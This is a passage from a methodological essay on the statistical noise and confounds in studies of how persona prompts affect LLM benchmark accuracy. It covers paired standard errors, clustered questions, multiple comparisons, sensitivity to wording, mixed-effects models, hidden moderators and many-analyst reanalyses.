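*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52 right. Each model always gives the same answers, so rerunning the test would give 50 and 52 every time. But with a new set of 100 questions, each score would typically move by about 5, so the test doesn't show that B is better. The difference would be conclusive only for someone who cared about just those 100 questions, whereas people who use persona prompts ask questions of their own.

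Temperature zero can even increase the noise from questions. The model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false question a 51% chance of being right becomes 100%, and a 49% chance becomes zero. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that this rounding triples the variance from the questions.

A persona that causes a shift from 49% to 51% therefore appears as a full gain on that question. Any added sentence, even one about a favourite colour, could flip many such close answers in both directions. This would raise both b and c and make the persona effect harder to measure, even if the sentence has no overall effect on accuracy.

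Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. For multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, he recommends using the probability the model gives the correct option as the score. A shift from 49% to 51% would then raise the question's score by 0.02 rather than by 1.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent, which is often untrue. Reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong.

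DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping in the scores of Anthropic models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction raised the standard error by only about 10%.

The correction for a persona effect uses the difference between the two prompts on each question. The analyst subtracts the average difference from each question's difference and adds up the results within each passage. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared passage totals, divided by the number of questions. If a persona helps on some passages and hurts on others, the totals will be large and the standard error will rise. If passages differ only in difficulty, subtracting the control score removes most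 of that variation, so the correction may be smaller than for DROP.

Paraphrases also create groups of related answers. Zheng and colleagues asked every question with four wordings of each persona, and four answers to the same question are much weaker evidence than answers to four different questions.

### Ten questions per category

The usual 95% interval also assumes that the sample is large enough for the estimate to follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

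The formula fails in extreme cases. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the standard error is zero, as if the model could never be wrong. If a persona changes no outcomes on 20 questions, b and c are both zero and so is the standard error, as if the persona certainly had no effect.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. For paired comparisons, they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption about how likely different accuracies are. These intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but a small test still gives an imprecise estimate.

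The MT-Bench results from Hu and colleagues come from a small test. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of its eight categories. Each question has two turns, and the researchers averaged the judge's scores for both, but the turns belong to the same conversation, so each category still has at most ten independent questions.

With ten questions, the 0.65-point changes in extraction and coding are each a total of only 6.5 points, which a single answer can account for. In the dice problem, the score fell from 9 without a persona to 1.5 with the maths persona. If those scores are averages over both turns, that one question lowered the model's maths average by 0.75.

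Hu and colleagues also report a margin beside each score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 7.40 ± 0.58 with the default prompt and 6.75 ± 1.0 with the matched expert. If the margins are standard errors, the coding loss is about half its standard error, and none of the eight category changes reaches two standard errors. If they are 95% margins, the gain in science and engineering and the loss in humanities would be significant, but the coding loss still would not.

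These calculations treat the two scores as independent, and a paired analysis might be more precise. Even so, ten questions per category are too few to support a theory about which kinds of task benefit from personas. The losses on MMLU are much better evidence because they come from thousands of questions.

### The best of 162 personas

If a researcher tests 162 equally good personas, their scores will still differ by chance, and one will score highest. If the errors are independent, that persona will look about 2.7 standard errors better than the average one. With a standard error of half a point, its apparent advantage would be about 1.3 points, more than three times the benefit that Zheng and colleagues found from matching a persona to the subject. In a new test, the same persona should score about average.

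In practice, the advantage would probably be smaller. The personas are tested on the same questions and often lead to the same answers, so chance largely raises or lowers their scores together. Their scores spread out less when their answers are more alike.

Significance tests have a similar problem. If 162 personas have no effect and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, about eight will appear significant, roughly half of them as improvements. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 162 tests, a persona's score would have to differ from the control's by about 3.6 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms but makes a small real effect much harder to detect.

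On the two main Qwen models, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the 162 personas, although chance alone would produce some in independent tests. Shared answers may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that the regression they describe accounts for differences between models but not between questions, so it loses some of the precision that pairing provides. At 70% accuracy, an unpaired comparison on 2,410 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, nearly three times the paired figure, so effects of about a point could have gone undetected.

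Hu and colleagues found that matched expert personas lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy by 2.7 points. A general loss of that size would be about two of these wider standard errors from zero, so many of the 162 personas should have shown a significant loss. Hu and colleagues' estimate is also precise, because with 14,042 questions the standard error is only about 0.4 points even if outcomes differ on 20% of them. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the conflict between the two studies on MMLU.

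A researcher can choose the best persona with one set of questions and test it with another, so that the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Zheng and colleagues did this for several of the selection methods that barely beat a random pick, but they kept only a fifth of their questions, about 480, for the final test. If two personas disagree on 5% of those questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point, so a half-point gain from a selection method would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

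### Choosing a persona after seeing the answers

Zheng and colleagues calculate one score by choosing the best persona for each question afterwards. They correctly call this score an upper bound, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the right persona would help.

Suppose a model always gets 70 out of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and guesses on the other 10, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Its average score is 75, with any persona or with none. For each of the 10 uncertain questions, at least one of 162 personas will almost certainly produce the right answer by chance. Choosing the best persona for each question therefore gives a score of 80, although no persona is better than the control. Choosing the worst persona for each question would give 70 and make personas look harmful.

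The inflation can be far greater on hard questions. If a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, and its answers with different personas are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 162 personas will get it right. Real answers are not independent, so the chance would be lower with most models, but the method still gives credit for lucky guesses.

A fairer comparison would give the control the same number of attempts. The researcher could ask the bare question 162 times at a normal temperature, or ask it with a different irrelevant sentence added each time, and again count the best answer. If personas did clearly better than this control, researchers would have a reason to keep looking for ways to match personas with questions. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the upper bound reflects useful personas or just luck over many attempts.

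The failure of the selection methods fits the luck explanation but doesn't prove it, because there could be a pattern that the methods were too crude to find.

### The worst of twelve names

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' Robustness measure, the lowest persona effect among twelve names or six favourite colours, selects in the other direction.

If errors are independent, the worst of twelve harmless names will score about 1.6 standard errors below the control on average. If each name and the control disagree on 10% of questions, that is a drop of about 3.6 points on the smallest task, a logic puzzle with 200 questions, and about 1.4 points on the largest, a set of 1,351 maths questions. The same model would therefore look less robust on the smaller task.

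The significance tests don't remove this problem. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a 5% threshold and do not mention a correction for multiple comparisons. In a two-sided test at that level, a harmless name has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop. The chance that none of twelve harmless names shows one is 0.975^12, or about 74%, so about 26% of tasks would show at least one significant drop by chance. For six colours, the figure is about 14%.

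These figures are probably somewhat too high. All the names are compared with the same control score, so if the control scored low by chance, every name will look better than it should. This may have happened in some tasks, because in 3% to 14% of them, depending on the model, even the worst name or colour did significantly better than no persona. Or almost any extra sentence may have helped on those tasks. In either case, the twelve tests are not independent because they share a control, and this makes the chance of at least one false drop lower than 26%.

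The lowest published rate of significant effects was 14%, for favourite colours in Qwen2.5-3B, which chance alone could produce. The highest was 59%, for colours in Llama-3.1-70B and for names in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance can't plausibly explain a rate that high, even if some of those effects were improvements. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details affect these Llama models, but only weak evidence that they affect the small Qwen model.

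Tests of a single expert persona don't have this problem. If one kind of expert persona, handwritten or generated, had no effect, only about 2.5% of tasks should show a significant loss by chance. Gemma-2-27B showed a significant loss on 22% of tasks with very narrow experts, so at least some of that harm is probably real.

Chance also cannot explain the largest drops for names and colours, which were close to 30 points. On a task with 200 questions, a 30-point drop means that the model answered 60 fewer questions correctly. Even if the added sentence changed whether the model was right on half of all questions, the standard error would be only 5 points, and the drop would be six standard errors. The study made more than 4,000 comparisons between an irrelevant persona and the control, but the largest difference due to chance among that many comparisons would usually be less than four standard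 errors.

A drop of that size must have a systematic cause. The name or colour may have changed how the model approached the task. It may also have changed the form of the answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers with a program that looked for set patterns in the text, and it could have missed correct answers that didn't fit them. Reading the answers from the affected tasks would show which of these happened, but adding more questions would not.

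## Wording, model and comparison prompt as sources of disagreement

Even a precise estimate of how the sentence "You are an expert in physics" changes one model's accuracy applies only to that sentence and that model. Readers usually want a conclusion about expert personas in general, but the estimate supports one only if other sentences, models and control prompts would give similar results.

### A sample of one sentence

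Psychologists who study language ran into this problem too. If people read ten particular nouns faster than ten particular verbs, the difference may come from those twenty words rather than from nouns and verbs in general. In 1973, Herbert Clark called ignoring this possibility the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) explain in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that researchers who commit it risk making broad claims that are false positives from one set of materials.

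In memory research, for example, Baddeley and colleagues compared short and long words matched on everything except how long they take to say, and people remembered the short ones better. Other researchers replicated the finding many times with the same words. But according to *Phonological similarity in the serial recall task hinders item recall*, every attempt with new words chosen by the same rules failed. Repeating the study with the original words could not have exposed this, because any peculiarity of those words would affect the repeat too.

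The remedy is to use several instances of a category whenever they might differ, which Wells (1999) calls stimulus sampling. The analysis also has to account for differences between the instances. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers seldom did this, even when they used pictures of a few people to represent a whole ethnic group. Wolsiefer points out that if the analyst ignores differences between the pictures, the results apply to new participants only when they see the same pictures. In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks and research sites and warned that ignoring such variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

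A finding that relies on one set of materials can still be true. One of Yarkoni's examples was verbal overshadowing, in which people who describe a criminal's appearance become worse at recognizing the criminal later. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*, a blog post, summarizes his point that a large replication had found the effect but was not enough to show that it was general. His doubt was reasonable, but *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports the effect with different materials.

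A persona sentence is also only one of many possible descriptions of that persona. Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *PHAnToM*, gave models eight personalities, each with a single description. The Machiavellian description lowered Llama 2's score by 33 points on a test of whether the model could tell which characters in a conversation were able to answer a question. The drop may be due to Machiavellian personas in general or only to that description. The effect also depends on the model, since none of the eight descriptions changed GPT-3.5's results by more than a few points.

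### An equation for persona effects

A mixed-effects model is a statistical equation that estimates an average effect and, separately, how much the effect varies from case to case. One version for persona studies is

score = μ + Q + M + x(β + w + q + m) + e

Here x is 1 for a persona prompt and 0 for the control. The average control score is μ, Q adjusts for question difficulty, and M adjusts for the strength of the language model. The average persona effect is β, and w, q and m are the amounts by which a particular wording, question or language model shifts the effect from β. The remaining variation is e.

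The analyst treats β as fixed, a single number to estimate. The terms w and q are random effects: the analyst treats the study's wordings and questions as draws from a larger population and estimates how widely that population varies. Leaving out w, q and m would mean assuming that a persona has the same effect with every wording, on every question and in every language model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering terms like q when the same item appears in both conditions, as it does in a persona study. A fuller equation would also include combinations of these terms, since a wording might help one language model and hurt another.

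*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) compares prompts for recommending products and reports that a role-play prompt lowered accuracy. Its equation has random effects for users and language models, which allow some language models to be more accurate than others, but it has no term for a prompt working better in some models than in others. It also has no term for wording, so the result applies only to the role-play prompt tested, not to role-play in general.

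Language models are harder than wordings to treat as a random sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers choose the models deliberately. The conclusions then apply only to the models in the study. Someone with a newer model needs conclusions that extend to it, but five models from three companies are a poor basis for predicting how it will behave.

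### Six wordings of the same expert

In a hypothetical example, a team tests the first sentence in the table on one model with 2,000 questions, and outcomes differ from the control on 10% of them. The team then tries five more wordings, each with 2,000 new questions.

| Wording | Persona effect (points) |
|---|---|
| "You are an expert in physics." | +2.5 |
| "Act as an expert in physics." | +0.4 |
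| "You are a physicist." | −1.2 |
| "Answer as an expert in physics would." | +1.6 |
| "You have a doctorate in physics." | −0.8 |
| "Imagine you are an expert in physics." | +0.5 |

The standard error for each wording is about 0.7 points. Taken alone, the first wording has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.9 points, which looks like a clear gain. The average effect of all six is 0.5 points. The effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 1.4 divided by the square root of 6, or about 0.57. With only six wordings, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.57 standard errors, or about −1.0 to 2.0 points.

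Both intervals are correct. The narrow one is about the first sentence, and the wide one is about physics experts as a category.

Chance in the choice of questions accounts for about a quarter of the variance between the six results (0.7² out of 1.4²). The remaining variance implies that the true effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With unlimited questions for the same six wordings, the standard error of the average would fall only from 0.57 to 0.49. Spreading the same 12,000 questions over 24 wordings would reduce it to about 0.38.

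If the true average effect were 0.5 points and the effects followed a bell curve, about a third of wordings would lower accuracy. Two teams that each chose one wording and measured it perfectly would then report effects in opposite directions nearly half the time.

Długosz and colleagues show how much such an analysis can change a published conclusion. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, took 100 school maths problems, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 models. The researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Because the 5,000 variants came from only 100 problems, Długosz and colleagues added a term for each problem when they retested 20 of the models, and only 8 showed a significant change. They then tested those eight with four other prompt formats, and five showed no significant change with any of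 them.

This shows that a claim about all the models depended on treating related questions as independent, and that several of the remaining results depended on the prompt. The other models may still have had a drop too small to detect with 100 problems.

### How much wording matters

Researchers disagree about the size of w for real prompts. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that models were highly sensitive to small changes in formatting. Messing cites a 76-point spread in accuracy from formatting alone. If that spread were typical, a persona effect of two points would hardly matter.

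Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the variation came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and in details such as whether the answer options had letters or numbers. For the multiple-choice tests, they first used log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without using a written reply. They then had an LLM judge compare each written reply with the correct answer.

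On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings were also much more stable with the judge. However, rule-based scores were about as stable as the judge's on a maths test where the program could recognize equivalent expressions.

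These results suggest that the early estimates of sensitivity were far too high for written answers, but the remaining variation is still large enough to matter for personas. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge was about 0.5 to 1 point for most models. Some of that is chance, but the difference in accuracy between two ordinary templates could still be as large as many persona effects.

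Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same outcome, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. The researchers see this as evidence of stability. Still, on about a quarter of all the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. This variation adds noise to any measurement of a small persona effect.

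More recent results mostly agree that rewording has modest effects:

- Messing tried four wordings on MMLU, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts.
- In *PersistBench* (2026), paraphrasing moved failure rates by between 0 and 8 points. That test had only 50 samples, so 8 points is four answers.

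Formatting still matters in some tests. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) estimates that changing the labels of answer options raised accuracy on questions about images by 5 to 6 points, while putting double brackets around them lowered it by 6. Scoring by likelihood also remains sensitive to phrasing in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that, in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, crediting the best paraphrase of each answer option narrowed the gap between English and Spanish versions of the same tests.

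Modest changes can reverse a conclusion when the effect under study is small. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 tasks in which language models label data for researchers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports that about 31% of the hypothesis tests led to incorrect conclusions, depending on the model and prompt.

When an LLM judge scores the responses, the results depend partly on the judge. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's instructions on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from differences in how the wording affected each judge.

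*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether features of a judge's prompt, including its role, explain how well different judges agree. Grouping the prompts by role explained no more of the variation than grouping them at random. But with only five paraphrases per set, random groupings explained 26% to 48% of it. A persona researcher who tries five sentences and then looks for a feature that explains why some worked can easily find one by chance.

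### How 47 papers worded their personas

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sampled 47 papers that used language models to simulate people from different social groups, 44 of which used persona prompts in ordinary language. Thirty papers addressed the model directly ("You are a..."), 14 described someone in the third person ("Think of a..."), four used an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about itself, and four wrote in the first person. Some papers used more than one format.

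The papers also identified the group in different ways. Twenty-six used a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", 12 used form-like categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), and four implied the group with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Two papers on "Hispanic personas" could therefore use prompts with very little text in common.

Lutz and colleagues combined three formats with three ways of naming the group and tested the nine combinations on five open models. They also phrased each prompt two ways, for example with "Act as" instead of "You are". The models' tasks were to describe themselves in character, write a social media profile or answer survey questions.

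The clearest differences were in the language of the replies. All the prompts were in English, but models playing Hispanic personas sometimes replied in another language. The table shows how often they did this in self-descriptions when the prompt named the group with a plain description.

| Model | "You are a..." | "Think of a..." | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 72.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
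| Gemma-3-27B | 36.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 2.8% | 12.6% |

The rate was practically zero in every model when the prompt used a name instead of a description. A researcher who tested OLMo-2-32B with only one of these prompts could therefore report a serious stereotype with "You are a Hispanic woman" or no sign of it with "Ms. Garcia". The interview format removed the problem in three of these models but gave the highest rate in the fourth, so the effect of format also depended on the model.

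Names and interviews also generally reduced stereotyped vocabulary. The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, then measured how unequal those counts were between groups. Names and interviews significantly reduced this inequality in all five models, while the second phrasing made no significant difference in any. Changing "You are" to "Act as" therefore seems to matter much less than changing how the prompt conveys the identity.

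The differences between prompts were modest on survey questions. The study did not measure accuracy on factual questions, so it can't show that an interview would improve an expert persona.

### 162 personas and 30 helpful assistants

If rewording a control prompt changes the score by two points, a two-point persona effect could be due to wording alone. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with both no persona and a set of 30 control phrases on seven models, including GPT-4. The control phrases were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. They mean practically the same thing, so any differences between their scores show the effect of wording.

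In every model and on every set of questions, scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the 30 paraphrases, whose scores mostly stayed close to the score without a persona. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three tests, the gap between GPT-4's best and worst personas was 4.6 points.

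This is good evidence that personas do more than add noise from rewording, though the comparison is slightly uneven. The best and worst of 162 prompts will usually be further apart than the best and worst of 30. The personas also include fascists and dictators, whom a model might reasonably play as misinformed. And "helpful assistant" appears constantly in many models' training data, so results may vary unusually little across its paraphrases. To measure wording noise for a physicist persona, a researcher would need 30 paraphrases of "physicist".

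Some effects were consistent across models. The atheist persona was among the top three on TruthfulQA in six of the seven models, and average MMLU accuracy rose with the persona's level of education.

Expert personas were less reliable. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all the prompts, including one with no persona, on questions from four fields. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, two places above the no-persona prompt. The best lawyer and technology personas also outranked the no-persona prompt in their own fields, but the average persona in each of those groups did not. On health questions, the no-persona prompt ranked first, and the 11 medical personas had an average rank of 58.6. Someone who tested only the best persona in each group would have reported that expert personas help in three of the four fields.

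Refusals depended even more on the exact words. Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of requests as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". On attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse when given the persona "homosexual person" as when given "gay person". The researchers note that "black" and "african-american" don't refer to exactly the same people, but the difference in meaning is far too small to explain a ninefold difference in refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also used one term for each group, so their high refusal rate for "a Black person" may be partly due to that wording.

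### What each control separates

A long persona prompt changes several things at once. Hu and colleagues' full maths persona calls the model a rigorous mathematician, but it also lists fields of mathematics, tells the model to double-check every operation, and warns about sign errors. Each control prompt removes some of these elements from the comparison and leaves others in. The last column of the table shows the persona effect on Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy where it can be calculated from Hu and colleagues' results.

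| Control prompt | What could explain a difference from the expert persona | Effect on Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Identity, instructions, mention of the topic, or simply more text | −2.3 |
| Default system prompt | The same, and the loss of the default "helpful assistant" role | −2.7 |
| Neutral text of equal length | Identity, instructions or mention of the topic | Not tested |
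| Random persona | Expertise that matches the question, and the instructions that come with it | +2.1 |
| Same instructions without a role | Identity | Not tested |

The same expert prompts therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the control, and both results are correct. A matched expert persona works better than a random one, but a user who can leave the persona out would do better still.

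Neutral text of equal length, such as a few plain sentences about the history of paper, shows whether any added paragraph would have had the same effect. Researchers should use several neutral texts, because no text is perfectly neutral, and even names and colours lowered accuracy in several models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested. The control with the same instructions but no persona matters most for personas that contain many instructions, such as the mathematician and the Safety Monitor.

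Hu and colleagues wrote expert personas for only two of MMLU's four subject groups. For the social sciences and a mixed group called "other", their "expert" prompt instead described a "genuinely helpful assistant". On Qwen, accuracy with the actual expert personas was the same as with the default prompt, at 68.3% in science and engineering and 63.6% in the humanities. The whole loss came from the two groups that used the helpful-assistant persona, where accuracy fell from 82.7% to 78.1% in the social sciences and from 76.4% to 70.7% in "other".

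This removes much of the conflict with Zheng and colleagues, who found that no persona significantly changed Qwen's accuracy. Some conflict remains because a separate analysis by Hu and colleagues shows losses in all four groups. Qwen's default prompt already calls it a helpful assistant, so the loss in the social sciences came from replacing one description of a helpful assistant with another.

Llama's collapse on social science questions also happened with the helpful assistant persona, but its accuracy on "other" subjects fell by only 6 points with the same persona. Hu and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring, so the collapse can't be due to a program failing to parse written replies. But the added text may have made the model more likely to pick certain option letters without changing its knowledge. Checking its written answers to the same questions would help settle this. Llama also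 lost about 14 points in each of the two groups with actual experts, so its losses don't all come from the substitute persona.

### The hidden-moderator debate

When two persona studies disagree, researchers can usually point to a difference in wording, model or comparison prompt. Psychologists call a condition that changes an effect a moderator. *It's time! Ten reasons to start replicating simulation studies* describes the hidden-moderator hypothesis, which holds that replications can fail because of features that affected the original result but that the original researchers had not consciously considered.

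Stroebe and Strack (2014) argued that an exact replication is an illusion in social psychology, because the same procedure can mean something different to other people at another time. A word that evokes old age in one decade may not do so in the next, and a replication that reused the word would then not prime the same idea. In support, Van Bavel and colleagues (2016) had raters judge how much the topics of 100 studies depended on time, place and culture, and found that the studies that seemed most dependent on context were less likely to replicate. Agee, Fourtassi and Monfils (2025), in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences*, add that researchers seldom account for the social environment of the people or animals they test.

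The best evidence on the other side comes from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries. According to *Kinds of Replication*, 15 of the findings replicated. For most effects, the laboratory or country made little difference to whether they appeared, and the variation that did occur was mainly among the larger effects. A review of 68 effects from similar projects also found that most varied little or not at all between sites. If culture or setting often determined whether an effect appeared, the failed findings should have succeeded in more places.

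Two more tests went against the hypothesis. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, looked at effects that the original researchers had already found in more than one way. Such effects should depend less on hidden details, but they did not replicate better in other laboratories. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* tests whether replications fail because less accomplished researchers run them, and reports no support for this.

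Many Labs 2 found that effects rarely depended on who took part or where, but this does not settle the matter for personas. Its laboratories followed common procedures, so its results are much weaker evidence about what would happen with new materials. The word-length effect was also very reliable until researchers changed the words. In a persona study, sending the same sentence to the same model from 36 countries would provide no evidence about other sentences.

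The evidence for moderators is also stronger in persona research than it was in priming research, because researchers have measured them within single studies. Lutz and colleagues changed only the prompt format and found large differences in language. Tan and colleagues gave the same description to several models and got very different results. Readers can reasonably suspect a similar cause when new studies disagree.

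Any two studies differ in some way, so it is always possible to find a difference and blame it for their disagreement. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* defends moderators but accepts that some of those proposed after a failed replication seem trivial and unrelated to theory. It argues that in the dispute over whether eye movements improve memory for words, researchers could have derived the relevant conditions from existing theories beforehand. It is fair to expect that of moderators in persona studies too.

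### Does the training stage decide?

Hu and colleagues propose the most ambitious moderator of persona effects, the stage of training that an ability comes from. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text and gains most of its knowledge. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and answer in ways that people prefer. According to Hu and colleagues, personas improve abilities that come from instruction tuning, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, and damage those that come from pretraining, such as recalling facts. They suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recall.

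Some of their results fit this explanation. They ordered their models by how strongly training had optimized them to follow system prompts, from Mistral to Qwen to Llama. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 1.9 points in Mistral, 7.0 in Qwen and 9.1 in Llama, and losses on MMLU grew in the same order. But three models is a very small sample, and Mistral already refused most of the requests, so its rate had less room to rise.

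The explanation is less convincing for MT-Bench, because Hu and colleagues appear to have sorted its categories after seeing the scores and could have sorted them to fit the opposite results. They count reasoning without examples as an ability that comes from pretraining, and use this to explain why mathematics scores fell. Yet they attribute the rise in the "reasoning" category to instruction tuning, because its answers benefit from structure. They attribute the fall in humanities scores to reliance on factual recall and the rise in science and engineering scores to better formatting, although both categories require facts and benefit from a clear layout.

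PRISM, their add-on that decides when to use a persona, used persona-trained behaviour more often in the categories where expert personas helped (a correlation of 0.65). But the researchers trained it on examples of which answers had improved with a persona, so its success shows that some requests benefit from one, but isn't an independent test of whether the training stage is the reason.

The researchers also scored the two groups of tasks differently. They based MMLU scores on the probabilities of option letters, while MT-Bench scores came from a judge that may give higher scores to longer and more structured answers. If personas disturb the letter probabilities and add structure, MMLU scores will fall and some MT-Bench scores will rise, whatever the model learned at each training stage. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking MMLU questions in open form and checking only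 whether the facts are right. Personas will still lower accuracy if the training-stage account is correct, but most of the loss will disappear if it came from the scoring.

A fair test would also sort the tasks before measuring any persona effect. Researchers could sort them by how much each improved between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. If Hu and colleagues are right, personas should help most on the tasks that tuning improved most. Personas should also do little damage to factual recall in the pretrained model, because it has not learned the instruction-following that, on their account, interferes with recall. A similar loss of recall in both versions would be strong evidence against the explanation, as would finding no relationship between the gains from tuning and the gains from personas.

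Some existing results already fit Hu and colleagues' account poorly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas left accuracy unchanged or improved it on most knowledge and reasoning tasks. Ji and colleagues found that personas made models worse at following formatting rules, an ability that instruction tuning teaches. Mistral scored lower with expert personas even in writing and role-play. Hu and colleagues could reply that Mistral responds differently because it has no default system prompt, but this would add a new moderator that needs testing on other models without a default system prompt.

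## How analysts' choices change the answer

Two teams can give one model the same questions and prompts, collect identical replies, and still publish different persona effects. Each team decides how to identify the answer in a reply, how to handle refusals, and how to test the difference between replies with and without the persona. Social scientists have measured how much such decisions matter by giving many analysts the same data.

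### One dataset, many teams

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means doubled odds of a red card, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams adjusted for 21 combinations of background variables. None of the factors examined, which were the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work, readily explained the spread in estimates.

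The 20-to-9 split overstates how much the teams disagreed, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The range of the estimates is stronger evidence of disagreement.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished became a co-author regardless of the result, and teams submitted their plans before running their models, so they had little reason to prefer one answer. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams reached 89 conclusions because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected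 the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include and which type of regression to use. They tried to predict the estimates from these decisions and the analysts' own characteristics, but 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. They attribute this remaining variance to many small decisions that analysts hardly notice making.

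In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the data included six measures of policy support, from jobs to housing. Immigration might reduce support for one policy and not another, so some of the spread in results may reflect different questions. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Persona researchers are often in that situation. The answer to "Do expert personas help?" differs depending on whether "help" refers to accuracy, depth or clarity.

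Famous many-analyst projects may also have picked unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers a random sample of 100 published studies, with at least five independent reanalyses of each. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts agreed less on the size of the effect, with only 34% of reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result.

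That tolerance of 0.05 standard deviations would be loose for a persona study. When a model gets 70% of questions right, it equals about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than many persona effects. Analysts could agree within that tolerance and still disagree about whether a persona helps.

### The garden of forking paths

These choices can mislead even a researcher who runs only one analysis, because there were many possible analyses and the researcher might have chosen another if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths".

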